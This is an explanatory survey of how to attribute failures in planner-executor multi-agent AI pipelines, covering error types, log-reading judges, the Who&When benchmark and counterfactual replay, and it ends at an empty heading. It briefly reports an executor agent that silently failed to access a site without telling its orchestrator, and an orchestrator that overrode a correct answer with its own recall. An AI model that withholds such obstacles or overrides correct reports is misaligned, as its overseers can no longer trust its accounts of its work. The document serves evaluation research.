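# Separating planner error from executor error in multi-agent AI pipelines

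## What counts as a planner error and what counts as an executor error

A planner-executor pipeline is an AI system that divides a job between two kinds of agent, each usually a large language model with its own instructions. The planner breaks the task into subtasks and assigns them to executors, which carry them out, mostly with tools such as web search, a file reader or a code interpreter. A planner that also routes work and revises the plan is called an orchestrator, and many papers call executors subagents or workers. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, lists the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support this arrangement. The model itself decides how to split the task, which is the key difference from systems whose designers hard-code the split, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

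That flexibility makes it hard to tell which component caused a failure. When a run (one attempt by the whole pipeline at one task) ends in a wrong answer, the plan may have been bad, an executor may have carried it out badly, or both. Researchers use the term failure attribution for assigning responsibility for a failed run, or for a low success rate over many runs, to a component or a step. They first have to decide what counts as each component's error, which is partly a matter of choice.

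### The pipeline, with a running example

Suppose a user asks which of three firms, one American, one German and one Japanese, grew its revenue most in dollar terms between 2024 and 2025. The planner plans to find each firm's revenue for both years, compute the growth and rank the firms. It then sends each executor a handoff, a message that assigns a subtask, such as "find the German firm's revenue for 2024 and 2025". The executor searches for the annual report, opens it, reads a table and returns a result. The planner may then replan by repeating a request or adding a step, and at the end it writes the final answer. The log of the run, which papers often call a trace or trajectory, records the messages, tool calls and results.

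Pipelines differ in how much of the executors' output reaches the planner. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an orchestrator whose context starts as the user's query. The system adds each executor's output to that context before the orchestrator picks the next executor. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) studies a static pipeline, in which the planner writes one plan at the start and plays no further part. These differences matter for blame because a planner can't correct an error that never reaches it.

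Now suppose the plan has no step for converting euros and yen into dollars, and the executor working on the German firm misreads the table, copying product sales of 480 million euros instead of total revenue of 530 million. The figures are invented. The American firm's revenue grew from 400 to 432 million dollars. The German firm's grew from 500 to 530 million euros while the euro rose from 1.00 to 1.10 dollars. The Japanese firm's grew from 60 to 66 billion yen while the yen fell from 0.80 to 0.72 US cents.

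| State of the run | American firm | German firm | Japanese firm | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors present | 8% | −4% | 10% | Japanese (wrong) |
| Conversion added, table still misread | 8% | 5.6% | −1% | American (wrong) |
| Table read correctly, no conversion | 8% | 6% | 10% | Japanese (wrong) |
| Both errors repaired | 8% | 16.6% | −1% | German (right) |

### Five kinds of error

When every executor reads its instructions correctly and returns exactly what the planner requested, a bad plan can still produce a wrong answer. Most evaluators would attribute this error to the planner alone. *VerifyMAS* (2026), a method for automated failure attribution, likewise excludes agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own action also contributed to the failure.

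If the plan had included the conversion step and the executor had still misread the table, the case would be a good plan badly executed. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 170 failed runs into nine categories, would classify the misread table as "misinterpretation of tool output". If the executor had instead skipped a conversion step that was in the plan, it would be a failure of plan adherence rather than a wrong plan. The distinction depends on whether the plan itself was correct, so someone has to judge the plan against the task without relying on the outcome.

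*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) avoids that judgement by counting something as a team plan only if carrying it out achieves the goal. Any failure must then come from the people or machines doing the tasks. A language model's plan, however, may fail even when it is carried out correctly. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) comes close to meeting the 2017 paper's condition by giving executors human-written plans, and the success rate was still only 36.4%. That points to executor error, provided that a plan a person finds adequate is also one the executor can follow.

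When the planner gives the executor an ambiguous instruction, the resulting error is hard to assign to either one. For example, "Find the German firm's revenue" is unclear if the report shows both product sales and total revenue. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gives a real example in which the task required a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator noted the constraint at step 14, the web-browsing executor overlooked it at step 16, and the violation surfaced at step 19. Wang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the orchestrator left something out or the executor was negligent.

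*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) compares handoff messages that leave out needed information to a problem in aviation and medicine, where a senior person assumes knowledge that a junior lacks and the junior does not speak up. A workable test is whether a competent reader with only the message and the tools would have known what to fetch. If not, the fault lies in the message, and it helps to record it separately because the repair is to reword the handoff, not replace a model. A handoff can also be clear but wrong, which is a planner error. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports an orchestrator that needed the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, but told its executor to look for a film of that title.

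Planners should catch some executor errors. For example, an executor might misread a table and return "480 million (product sales)" when the planner requested a different figure. If the planner uses the number anyway, both have made a mistake, because comparing the label with the request would have saved the run. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, looked for this pattern in Who&When, a public benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs in which each failure is attributed to one agent. In 58.7% of the runs, a verifier or orchestrator did not flag the decisive error, the one whose correction would have rescued the run, and the failure is attributed to a different agent. However, Du and Chen inferred from the agents' role names that they had a duty to speak up, and whether they had that duty is the point in dispute.

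A planner can only check what it receives. In the experiments of Stojanovska and colleagues, the orchestrator received only the executors' final answers, not their tool use. One executor could not open a World Bank page because the site barred bots, but it did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending it the same request. Checking can also introduce errors. When an executor correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, the orchestrator overruled it in favor of its own recollection, 2022.

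Planners that do catch errors also complicate the count. Zhu and colleagues observed orchestrators rearranging the remaining work to compensate for executor failures, which made the orchestrators' own job harder. They think this partly explains why they attribute 67.7% of failures to orchestrators, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports 18–29% for other systems.

The last kind is a plan that these particular executors cannot carry out. The plan includes the conversion step and a clear handoff, but the German report exists only as a scanned image and no executor has a tool for reading scans. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, counts this as a planner error. Its listed failures include choosing a helper without regard to its model card (a short description of what the model can do) and setting a subtask too broad for one helper to finish. That is fair if the planner had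 the cards, but if the developer never told it which tools the executors had, the pipeline design is at fault. One could equally argue that the executor should have reported the problem instead of guessing a number.

### Why two of the five need a stated rule

Blame for an uncaught error or an infeasible plan depends on who was supposed to check results and who was supposed to know the executors' limits, even when the log leaves no doubt about what each agent did. Du and Chen borrow the structure of negligence law to separate what an agent did from what it was supposed to do. They ask whether the agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach changed the outcome, and what harm followed. When they held the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

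In the running example, the planner is partly at fault for the 480 million if the rules require it to compare every returned figure with a second source. If the rules let it rely on whatever the executors return, it is not at fault.

The planner's blame also depends on what it knew about the executor's limits. Alechina and colleagues define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across the situations that someone considers possible, weighted by their probability. In the scanned report example, suppose the planner's information gave a 90% chance that the executor could read scans, and sending the scan would be fully responsible for the failure if it couldn't. The planner's blame is then 0.1. For the same run, its blame would be 1 if the tool list plainly showed no scan reader.

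The evaluator should write down each component's duties, preferably before opening the logs, because afterwards it is easy to find a rule that blames the component one already suspected. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and were deliberately not shown what a correct strategy looked like. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2% and only one marked 56.1%. Barke and colleagues, whose annotators shared definitions and guidelines, report a mean kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The contrast is consistent with shared definitions improving agreement, but it is only suggestive because the two figures measure different things on different runs.

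### Why one success rate cannot separate the components

Suppose a run succeeds only when the plan is sound and the executors carry it out properly, and suppose the two are independent. If the planner produces a sound plan with probability *p* and the executors carry out a sound plan with probability *e*, the success rate is

*S* = *p* × *e*.

A strong planner with a weak executor might have an overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the same as a weak planner with a strong executor (0.5 × 0.9). Running more tasks measures the 0.45 more precisely but doesn't show which component is weaker, because there is one equation and two unknowns.

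Zambrano and colleagues tried different planner and executor models on 158 hard web tasks. When plans were written as ordinary lists of subgoals, about 1.7% of runs succeeded with Qwen 2.5-VL as the planner and GPT-4.1-mini as the executor. With the roles swapped, about 1.8% succeeded. We can't tell from these two figures which model plans better, although these are older models on tasks picked for their difficulty, and almost any two pairings would look alike with scores this near zero.

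The formula is also too simple. Some planners suit some executors better than others, which statisticians call interaction. Runs can also succeed in spite of an error. If exchange rates had not changed, the missing conversion would have done no harm, and the run would have counted in the plan's favour. Executors also stray from their plans, and a success by an executor that ignored its plan is very little evidence about the planner. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave a general-purpose executor a written plan and checked whether it completed the steps in order. It did so in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the model.

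### Three questions that need different evidence

People who ask whether the planner or the executor is at fault may want to know what caused a particular run to fail, which component does worse on average, or which one is worth changing, and these questions can have different answers.

Finding what broke a particular run means examining its log and, ideally, rerunning it with something corrected. There may not be a single error responsible. In the table above, the run still fails if only the plan or only the reading is repaired, so neither step is the decisive error. Under the definition that Alechina and colleagues use, the two errors together are the cause, and each has a responsibility of one half because two changes are needed to reverse the outcome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a harder situation, "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable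 actions combine into a failure that can be attributed only to the whole set of agents.

Determining which component does worse on average requires many runs and a reference for comparison, meaning a fixed planner or executor that the evaluator could put in the same place. Counting errors from one pairing of planner and executor is not enough, because confusing plans can make a good executor look error-prone.

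Which component to change depends on the repairs available. In 100 runs of the revenue task, for example, 30 might fail only because an executor misread a table and 10 only because the plan left out the conversion. A better executor model would prevent 15 of the 30 misreadings but raise the price of every run. Instructing the planner to compare each figure with a second source would catch 20 of them. The planner is then the component to change, even though the executors made most of the errors.

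Sports analysts have worked on a version of the averaging problem for decades. The planner resembles a coach, who decides what the team will attempt and who will attempt it, and the executors resemble the players. The scoreboard shows only their joint result, so a mediocre player who always appears beside excellent teammates will look excellent too. Analysts have built regressions to correct for this. An evaluator with access to the pipeline can also run an experiment that no league can, running the same task fifty times with one planner and fifty times with another while keeping the executors the same. The sports methods are therefore most useful to someone who has the logs but cannot rerun the system.

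## Labelling failed runs by reading their logs

The most common way to find the cause of a failure is to read the run's log and identify the agent and step at fault. A developer can do this by hand or give the log to a language model, called a judge. The method requires only the log, so it works even when the system can't be rerun, but it is not very accurate. On the first public benchmark, the best judges identified the right agent in about half of the failed runs and the right step in about one in seven.

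### The decisive error

A failed run often contains several mistakes, so whoever reads the log needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run recorded in log τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take the action of one agent at one step, replace it with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the new log is τ′, the original action was a decisive error when

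*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

When several actions meet this condition, only the earliest one counts. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the first symptom a reader notices may be a later consequence of that action. The reader therefore has to work backwards from the symptom.

The rule can be read in two ways. Suppose the log of the revenue run from the previous section has eight steps. At step 1 the planner writes a plan without a currency conversion, at step 5 the executor returns the misread German figure, and at step 8 the planner names the wrong firm. If the executor still misreads the table after step 1 is corrected, neither error is decisive, as before. But Zhang and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that correcting step 1 also removes the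 misreading at step 5, so the failure is attributed entirely to the planner. The literal reading blames whichever agent made the first mistake, which puts the planner at a disadvantage because it always acts first.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues instead label failures in their TraceElephant benchmark by the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. An executor's mistake doesn't count as that step while another agent with an explicit duty to check it could still correct it. If that agent fails to do so, it is the one at fault. Suppose that in a version of the revenue run, the plan is sound, the executor returns "480 million (product sales)", and the planner has an explicit duty to compare each figure with its request. Under this rule the planner is at fault for accepting the number, whereas under the earliest-error rule the executor is at fault for returning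 it. *ASCon* (2026) avoids having to choose one agent by using labels that can list several, each with its own steps and types of failure.

A judge that only reads the log predicts how the run would have ended with the correction, without testing it, so *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes the verdict as an approximation of the definition. Testing the correction requires replaying the run, which the next section covers.

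### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the dataset used to evaluate most later methods. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of them, one per question, and each contributes one log of at most ten steps. The other 58 logs, which have up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as WebSurfer, a web-browsing agent. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that CaptainAgent and Magentic-One both used GPT-4o. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of research tasks for AI assistants.

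Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes a log. When a browsing agent came back without a fact, for example, they had to visit the websites to check whether the fact was there. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed those until they agreed. Unlike these experts, In and colleagues would rather keep such disagreements, because they see disagreement as a sign that the failure has more than one defensible explanation.

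The written guideline for the experts also departs from the formal definition. If several agents made mistakes, the experts had to choose the most serious mistake, which need not be the earliest. If no agent made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. The procedure didn't include rerunning a corrected log, so an accuracy figure on Who&When measures how often a judge agrees with these three experts.

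### Three ways to prompt a judge

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of showing the log to a judge. In the first, the judge reads the whole log at once and identifies an agent and a step. In the step-by-step version, it reads from the beginning, checks after each step whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the solution, and stops at the first such error it finds. In binary search, it selects the half of the log it considers to contain the most critical mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

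The choice of search method can determine whether the planner or the executor is blamed. In the eight-step revenue log, a step-by-step judge that notices the missing conversion stops at step 1 and blames the planner, before reaching the misread table at step 5. A judge that misses the omission, which is easy to do because nothing in the plan is false, stops at step 5 and blames the executor. A judge using binary search must first choose between steps 1–4 and steps 5–8, and each half contains one of the two errors.

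The accuracy figures below are averages over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer in the judge's prompt. The judge was GPT-4o. The token counts cover only the Magentic-One logs.

| How the judge reads the log | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
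| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, therefore come from two different methods. Reading the whole log helps a judge identify the agent at fault, but the judge then picks the step less accurately than random guessing would. Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by having a whole-log judge name the agent and then checking only that agent's actions one by one. On the Magentic-One logs, this correctly identified 57.0% of agents and 12.3% of steps, using 149,177 tokens per log. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to almost zero for all three ways of reading.

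In TraceElephant, by contrast, the whole-log judge was the best of the three on both measures, correctly identifying 62.2% of agents and 28.1% of steps when it had the correct answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that their logs, which contain more steps, overload a judge that rereads the history at every step. An evaluator should test more than one way of reading logs on a few hand-labelled examples before choosing one.

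High agent accuracy is also easier to achieve than it sounds. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in one log, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. When the only choices are planner and executor, a judge can even score well without reading the log. In the failures that Zhu and colleagues labelled, a judge that always answered "orchestrator" would be right 67.7% of the time.

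### What later methods improved

One improvement was to show the judge the full prompt each agent received as well as what it wrote. Who&When logs leave out the full prompt. Suppose the planner asks for "total revenue", the software shortens the message on its way to the executor, and the executor returns product sales. A reader who sees only outputs would blame the executor, which never received the word "total". Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be attributed reliably from outputs alone.

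One study also recorded the inputs for 220 failed runs of three systems. Its best log-reading judge, an agent that could look up individual steps, correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, accuracy was 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Replaying part of the run raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

Early errors remained the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One logs, step accuracy was 8% when the labelled error was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues think this is because a bad decomposition or assignment may cause no visible problems until much later. If so, judges are worst at locating the errors that planners typically make.

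Other researchers shortened or reorganized what the judge reads. Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, propose ECHO, which keeps the full text of steps next to the one under examination, the key decisions from steps two or three away, brief summaries of steps a little further off, and only milestones beyond that. Three judges then vote under different instructions; one may be told to require definitive proof and another to consider several culprits. ECHO weights each vote by the judge's stated confidence. It named the right agent in about 68% of cases and the right step in about 28%, and cost 15 cents a log. Using six judges instead of three didn't help.

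Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, divides the log into subtasks, writes a goal and acceptance criteria for each, and works backwards from the end to find which subtask, then which agent, then which step fell short. It then checks each suspected step. If the step received bad data, CHIEF moves the blame to where the data first went wrong, and if a later step repaired the damage, CHIEF no longer suspects it. All of these stages seem necessary, because giving the judge only the graph of subtasks and dependencies cut agent accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 50.0% to 37.9%, whereas the full method reached 77.6% (with the correct answer supplied). CHIEF also draws on human-written solutions to other questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same sources as the test, so developers without such solutions for their own tasks may get worse results.

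A third approach removes most of the log before it goes to a judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a neural network on successful runs to reproduce the features of each step. Their filter, DUO-TRACE, ranks the steps of a failed run mainly by how badly the network reproduces them. It passes the highest-ranked fifth to the judge, along with the steps directly before and after each one in the chain of calls. Across six judging methods, it raised agent accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and step accuracy by 7.7. The best combination paired DUO-TRACE with CORRECT, an earlier method that uses a store of known errors, and reached 72.3% agent accuracy and 50.0% step accuracy.

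The top fifth of steps, ranked by strangeness, included the labelled step in 91.4% of the Magentic-One logs and 98.4% of the others. But a strange step isn't necessarily the one that caused the failure, and the researchers warn that the filter can drop a failure that resembles normal behavior. A plan that omits a currency conversion looks like any other plan, so I expect the filter to miss planner omissions more often than executor crashes.

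The next table compares these methods on Who&When when the judge did not have the correct answer.

| Method | Judge model | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, Magentic-One logs | Agent, CaptainAgent logs | Step, CaptainAgent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | GPT-4o | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| ECHO, as published | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 26.8% | 67.2% | 27.2% |
| ECHO, rerun | Qwen3.5-plus | 48.3% | 22.4% | 57.9% | 42.1% |
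| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| CORRECT with DUO-TRACE | Qwen3.5-plus | 72.4% | 31.0% | 72.2% | 58.7% |

The judge models differ, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the methods. The two ECHO rows come from different teams and differ by almost 20 points on agents in the Magentic-One logs. Chen and colleagues also tried to reproduce ECHO and three other methods, couldn't match the published numbers, and left the four methods out of their comparison. There are only 58 Magentic-One logs, so a score of 72.4% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, and current ones may do better. *CoLFA* (November 2026) uses the handoffs between agents to choose which steps the judge examines.

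### Who is at fault when a run goes in circles

Many failed runs end in a loop in which the planner keeps issuing commands and the executor keeps failing. CHIEF has an explicit rule for this case. It holds the planner responsible if the planner repeats essentially the same command despite repeated error signals, and the executor responsible if it still returns bad results when the planner makes valid changes of strategy, such as trying another tool.

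In one example, Wang and colleagues blame the planner for a failed run in which WebSurfer reported that version 1 of something was obsolete and linked to version 2, but the planner kept ordering searches about version 1. In another, they blame the executor. The planner had asked for a place in a certain area with self-service printing that was open 24 hours. WebSurfer ignored the self-service condition, and ignored it again after the planner pointed this out and restated the conditions. Blaming the executor seems right, but the planner's "change of strategy" was to repeat its request, so a strict reader of the rule could blame the planner.

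The rule gives the wrong answer when the executor can't do what any of the new strategies require. Take the scanned German report from the previous section, which no executor had a tool to read. The planner first tells the executor to open the report and find total revenue, then to search the file for the word "revenue", then to copy out the income statement. The planner has changed its approach twice and the executor has failed three times, so the rule assigns the error to the executor. Any other model with the same tools would have failed too. If the planner had a list of the tools, the planner is at fault, because it should have looked for the figure elsewhere, perhaps in a press release. If it had no list, the developer is at fault.

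One could argue that CHIEF's rule still holds, because it requires *valid* changes of strategy and these were not valid, since they could not be carried out. To apply the rule this way, the judge needs information about what the executor was able to do, which a log of messages may not contain.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake. In the World Bank case from the previous section, the planner kept sending the same request because the executor never reported that the site barred bots. Someone reading the full log would see the site's refusals and the repeated requests, and would blame the planner for ignoring errors it never received. Before applying the rule, an evaluator should therefore check that the errors reached the planner and that the executor had the tools to carry out at least one of the instructions.

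### Sorting failures by type

To choose a repair, a developer needs to know the type of failure as well as the agent and step involved. The best-known classification of failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) (Cemri et al., 2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that MAST sorts 1,642 logs from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure. These types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design or instructions, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the groups made up 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% of failures, respectively, in an earlier set of just over 200 logs.

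These percentages don't show what share of failures came from planners and what share from executors. The MAST type "fail to ask for clarification" accounted for 6.8% in the runs that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classified. It describes an executor that goes ahead with an ambiguous handoff, so both sides contributed. Another type, "incorrect verification" (9.1%), could be the work of a planner, an executor or a separate checking agent. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, accordingly treats failure types as descriptions that help with attribution and repair. Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models alone will remove these failures. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they argue that even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail badly if their structure is flawed.

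### Why two studies disagree about planners

The two studies mentioned in the previous section conflict on which component usually causes failures, which is what developers would most like to know. Zhu and colleagues attribute only 32.4% of failures to executors, while Chen and colleagues attribute 18–29% to planners and orchestrators.

| | Zhu and colleagues | *Seeing the Whole Elephant* |
|---|---|---|
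| Systems | Research writer, coding team, web browser, document retrieval | CaptainAgent, Magentic-One, SWE-Agent |
| Tasks | Seven benchmarks, including GAIA, AssistantBench and HumanEval (programming) | GAIA, AssistantBench and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) |
| Models | GPT-4o as orchestrator, GPT-4 and GPT-4o as executors | One fixed configuration for each system and task set |
| Choice of labels | Orchestrator failure (planning or routing) or executor failure (tool use) | Any component, plus a step |
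| Rule | Type of error | Step at which failure became inevitable |

Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the systems and tasks. Zhu and colleagues found the highest orchestrator share, 79.0%, in the document retrieval system, where the orchestrator had to reconcile conflicting reports. SWE-Agent, by contrast, is a single agent, and Chen and colleagues label its planning and code-editing functions separately. The code-editing function caused many of its failures.

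But the systems overlap too much for this to be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues based their coding team on Magentic-One, and the orchestrator's share was at least 63.8% in every system they studied. Who&When provides a third set of labels for Magentic-One, also running GPT-4o, and its experts blamed WebSurfer more often than any other agent, including the orchestrator. The difference in models is therefore an unlikely explanation too.

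The labelling rules are a more likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues' annotators could label an error as either a planning and routing error or a tool error, and the appendix explains these options in only a few words. Neither option covers an executor that uses its tools correctly and then reasons badly. Chen and colleagues' annotators could name any component. They also had to blame an orchestrator that missed an error it had a duty to catch, which should raise the planners' share, but the share was still low. Labelling one set of logs under both rules would show how much the rules matter, and Du and Chen's experiment with standards of duty suggests they could matter a great deal.

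Zhu and colleagues' partial explanation is that compensating for executor failures makes the orchestrator's job harder. Suppose an executor fails three times to fetch the German report. The planner rewrites the plan each time, loses track of which figures it already has and stops too early. The log ends with an obvious planning failure, although the trouble began with the executor. The planner would have appeared less at fault if it had given up at the first error.

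A separate experiment in the same paper supports the first half of this account. The researchers measured how strongly the orchestrator's uncertainty about which agent to call next fluctuated. This measure fell from 3.16 to 0.49 when they replaced the executors' outputs with clean, correct evidence, and rose to 9.85 when they inserted errors. Bad executor output seems to disturb the orchestrator, but the experiment didn't measure which agent was then blamed for the failure. The account also can't explain the gap between the two studies, because Magentic-One's orchestrator replans after failures in TraceElephant too.

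### What a share of failures means

A planner's share of failures differs from its error rate, which also depends on how often the whole system fails. In TraceElephant, 220 of 380 runs failed, so a planner share of 18–29% means that planners were at fault in roughly 10 to 17 of every 100 runs. If another system failed in 10 of 100 runs and its planner caused 6 of those failures, that planner's share would be 60%, but it would be the more reliable planner, at least on tasks of equal difficulty.

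A component's share of failures also changes when the other component gets better or worse. Suppose the planner causes 25 of 100 failures and the executors cause 75. If a better executor model prevents half of the executor failures, about 63 failures remain, and the planner's share rises from 25% to about 40% even though the planner hasn't changed. A developer tracking progress should therefore count each component's failures per 100 runs, using the same tasks and labelling rule each time.

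Labels used this way can show where to look first. Zhang and colleagues found that all three prompting methods identified WebSurfer as the agent most often at fault in Magentic-One, as the experts had, even though the judges were often wrong about individual runs. This is a fairly weak test, however, and exact shares of failures need a correction for the judge's error rate. Even if every label were correct, the shares would not show how many failed runs would succeed with a better planner. In the revenue run, a label that names only the planner leaves out the misread table, and the run would fail again after the developer repaired the plan.

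## Replaying a failed run with one part corrected

To test whether a better plan would have saved a failed run, an evaluator can restart the pipeline with a corrected plan and let the run continue. Researchers call this counterfactual replay. It takes more resources than reading logs and works only if the pipeline can return to an earlier state.

### The procedure

The evaluator restores the pipeline to its state just before the suspected step, puts a corrected step in place of the original, and lets the same agents carry on by themselves. The evaluator then restores the same state again, puts the original step back and lets the agents carry on from there too. Both versions need several replays, because the agents' outputs vary. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this procedure to score models that diagnose failures in simulated back-office work, such as issuing refunds. If *s*(*t*,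 *a*) is the number of successes in *k* replays with action *a* at step *t*, a proposed correction *a*′ scores

*s*(*t*, *a*′)/*k* − *s*(*t*, *a*)/*k*.

They use *k* = 5. The subtraction accounts for the fact that a failed run sometimes succeeds on a second try with nothing corrected. Successful runs can also fail when repeated. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful runs of web-task pipelines three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

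Leaving out the untouched replays can be very misleading. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed failed runs of MathChat, a team of problem-solving agents, with and without correcting a local error. On GSMPlus, a set of school maths problems, 49.4% of the corrected replays and 42.1% of the untouched ones succeeded, so the corrections added 7 points, with an interval that includes zero. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the rates were 42.0% and 1.0%, so the corrections added 41 points. The corrected replays alone would have made the corrections look about equally useful on both.

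The untouched replays also have to start at the same step as the corrected ones. Canale and Soulis kept only failed runs that rarely recovered when replayed untouched from the first irreversible action. An average of 3.5% of these replays succeeded, compared with 27.7% when they restarted the same runs at random steps.

### An example with 20 replays

In the eight-step revenue run, the plan at step 1 has no currency conversion and the executor misreads the German table at step 5. The evaluator runs four sets of 20 replays, one for each combination of plan and German figures, all starting just after step 1. The plan is either the original or one with the conversion added. The German figures are either those the executor returns in that replay or the correct ones, supplied by the evaluator. Everything else runs live. The results are invented.

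| What the evaluator corrected | Successes out of 20 | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5–36% |
| The plan | 14 | 48–86% |
| The executor's figures | 6 | 15–52% |
| Both | 18 | 70–97% |

Correcting the plan raised the success rate by 55 points (95% interval roughly 25 to 73). If the correction had no effect, a gap this large would occur in about one in a thousand such experiments, so errors in the plan clearly contributed to the failures.

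Correcting the executor's figures raised the success rate by 15 points, but the interval runs from −11 to 39. If nine successes were divided at random between two sets of 20, the split would be at least as uneven as 6 and 3 about 45% of the time. The last row allows a second comparison for the executor, since 18 replays succeeded with both corrections and 14 with only the plan corrected. Averaging the two comparisons gives a gain of 17.5 points and an interval from about 0 to 35, which still doesn't rule out luck. The evaluator would need about 120 replays in each set to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from a true rate of 15%.

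Correcting the plan alone rescued 14 replays because the executor opens the report again in each replay and often reads it correctly. The same repair produces a wrong answer in the first section's table because the misreading stays in place there. An evaluator who wants to know about this particular misreading should hold the 480 million fixed, while one who wants to know how well the plan works with this executor in general should let the executor read the report again. An evaluator can blame different components for the same failed run depending on which design they use.

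### What has to stay the same

A replay is a fair test only if the correction is the only difference. Everything before the correction has to match the original run, including files, web pages, the agents' memory and the tools' internal state. After the correction, the models should make fresh random choices in each replay, since otherwise 20 replays could all be identical.

One way to rebuild the part of the run before the correction is to restart the pipeline and answer each model call and tool call with the recorded result. Luan and colleagues' system, SymTrace, does this and stops if a request differs from the recorded one. It can't control what happens after the correction. In one case, Wikipedia's servers responded normally to the original run but returned an error to the replay. Saved copies of web pages solve part of this problem, but a corrected plan may send an executor to a page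 that nobody saved.

Alternatively, the evaluator can repeat the recorded actions and check that each gives the same output as before. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for coding runs with the network switched off. They could reproduce 70 of 94 runs and dropped the rest, so their results cover only failures in reproducible conditions.

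Restored copies of a run can match one another and still differ from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of 24 states in an environment where tools fail at random. The restored copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, and every copy matched once that was saved too. A check of the copies therefore has to include the original run or a full re-execution of it. The mismatches never changed the final outcome in this experiment, and it is unknown how often such mismatches alter what a language model does.

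Model outputs are harder to hold constant. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that models served over the internet can respond differently to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah's tool therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions.

An evaluator can also easily correct a message but forget to correct its other effects. Suppose the executor both reported 480 million and saved it in a shared spreadsheet. If the evaluator corrects only the report, the planner sees two figures that disagree, which might never happen in a real run. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) takes its title from this problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a coding benchmark, ChainSWE, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct repository and 36.5% when they inherited the results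 of earlier work.

### DoVer: rerunning with a new plan or instruction

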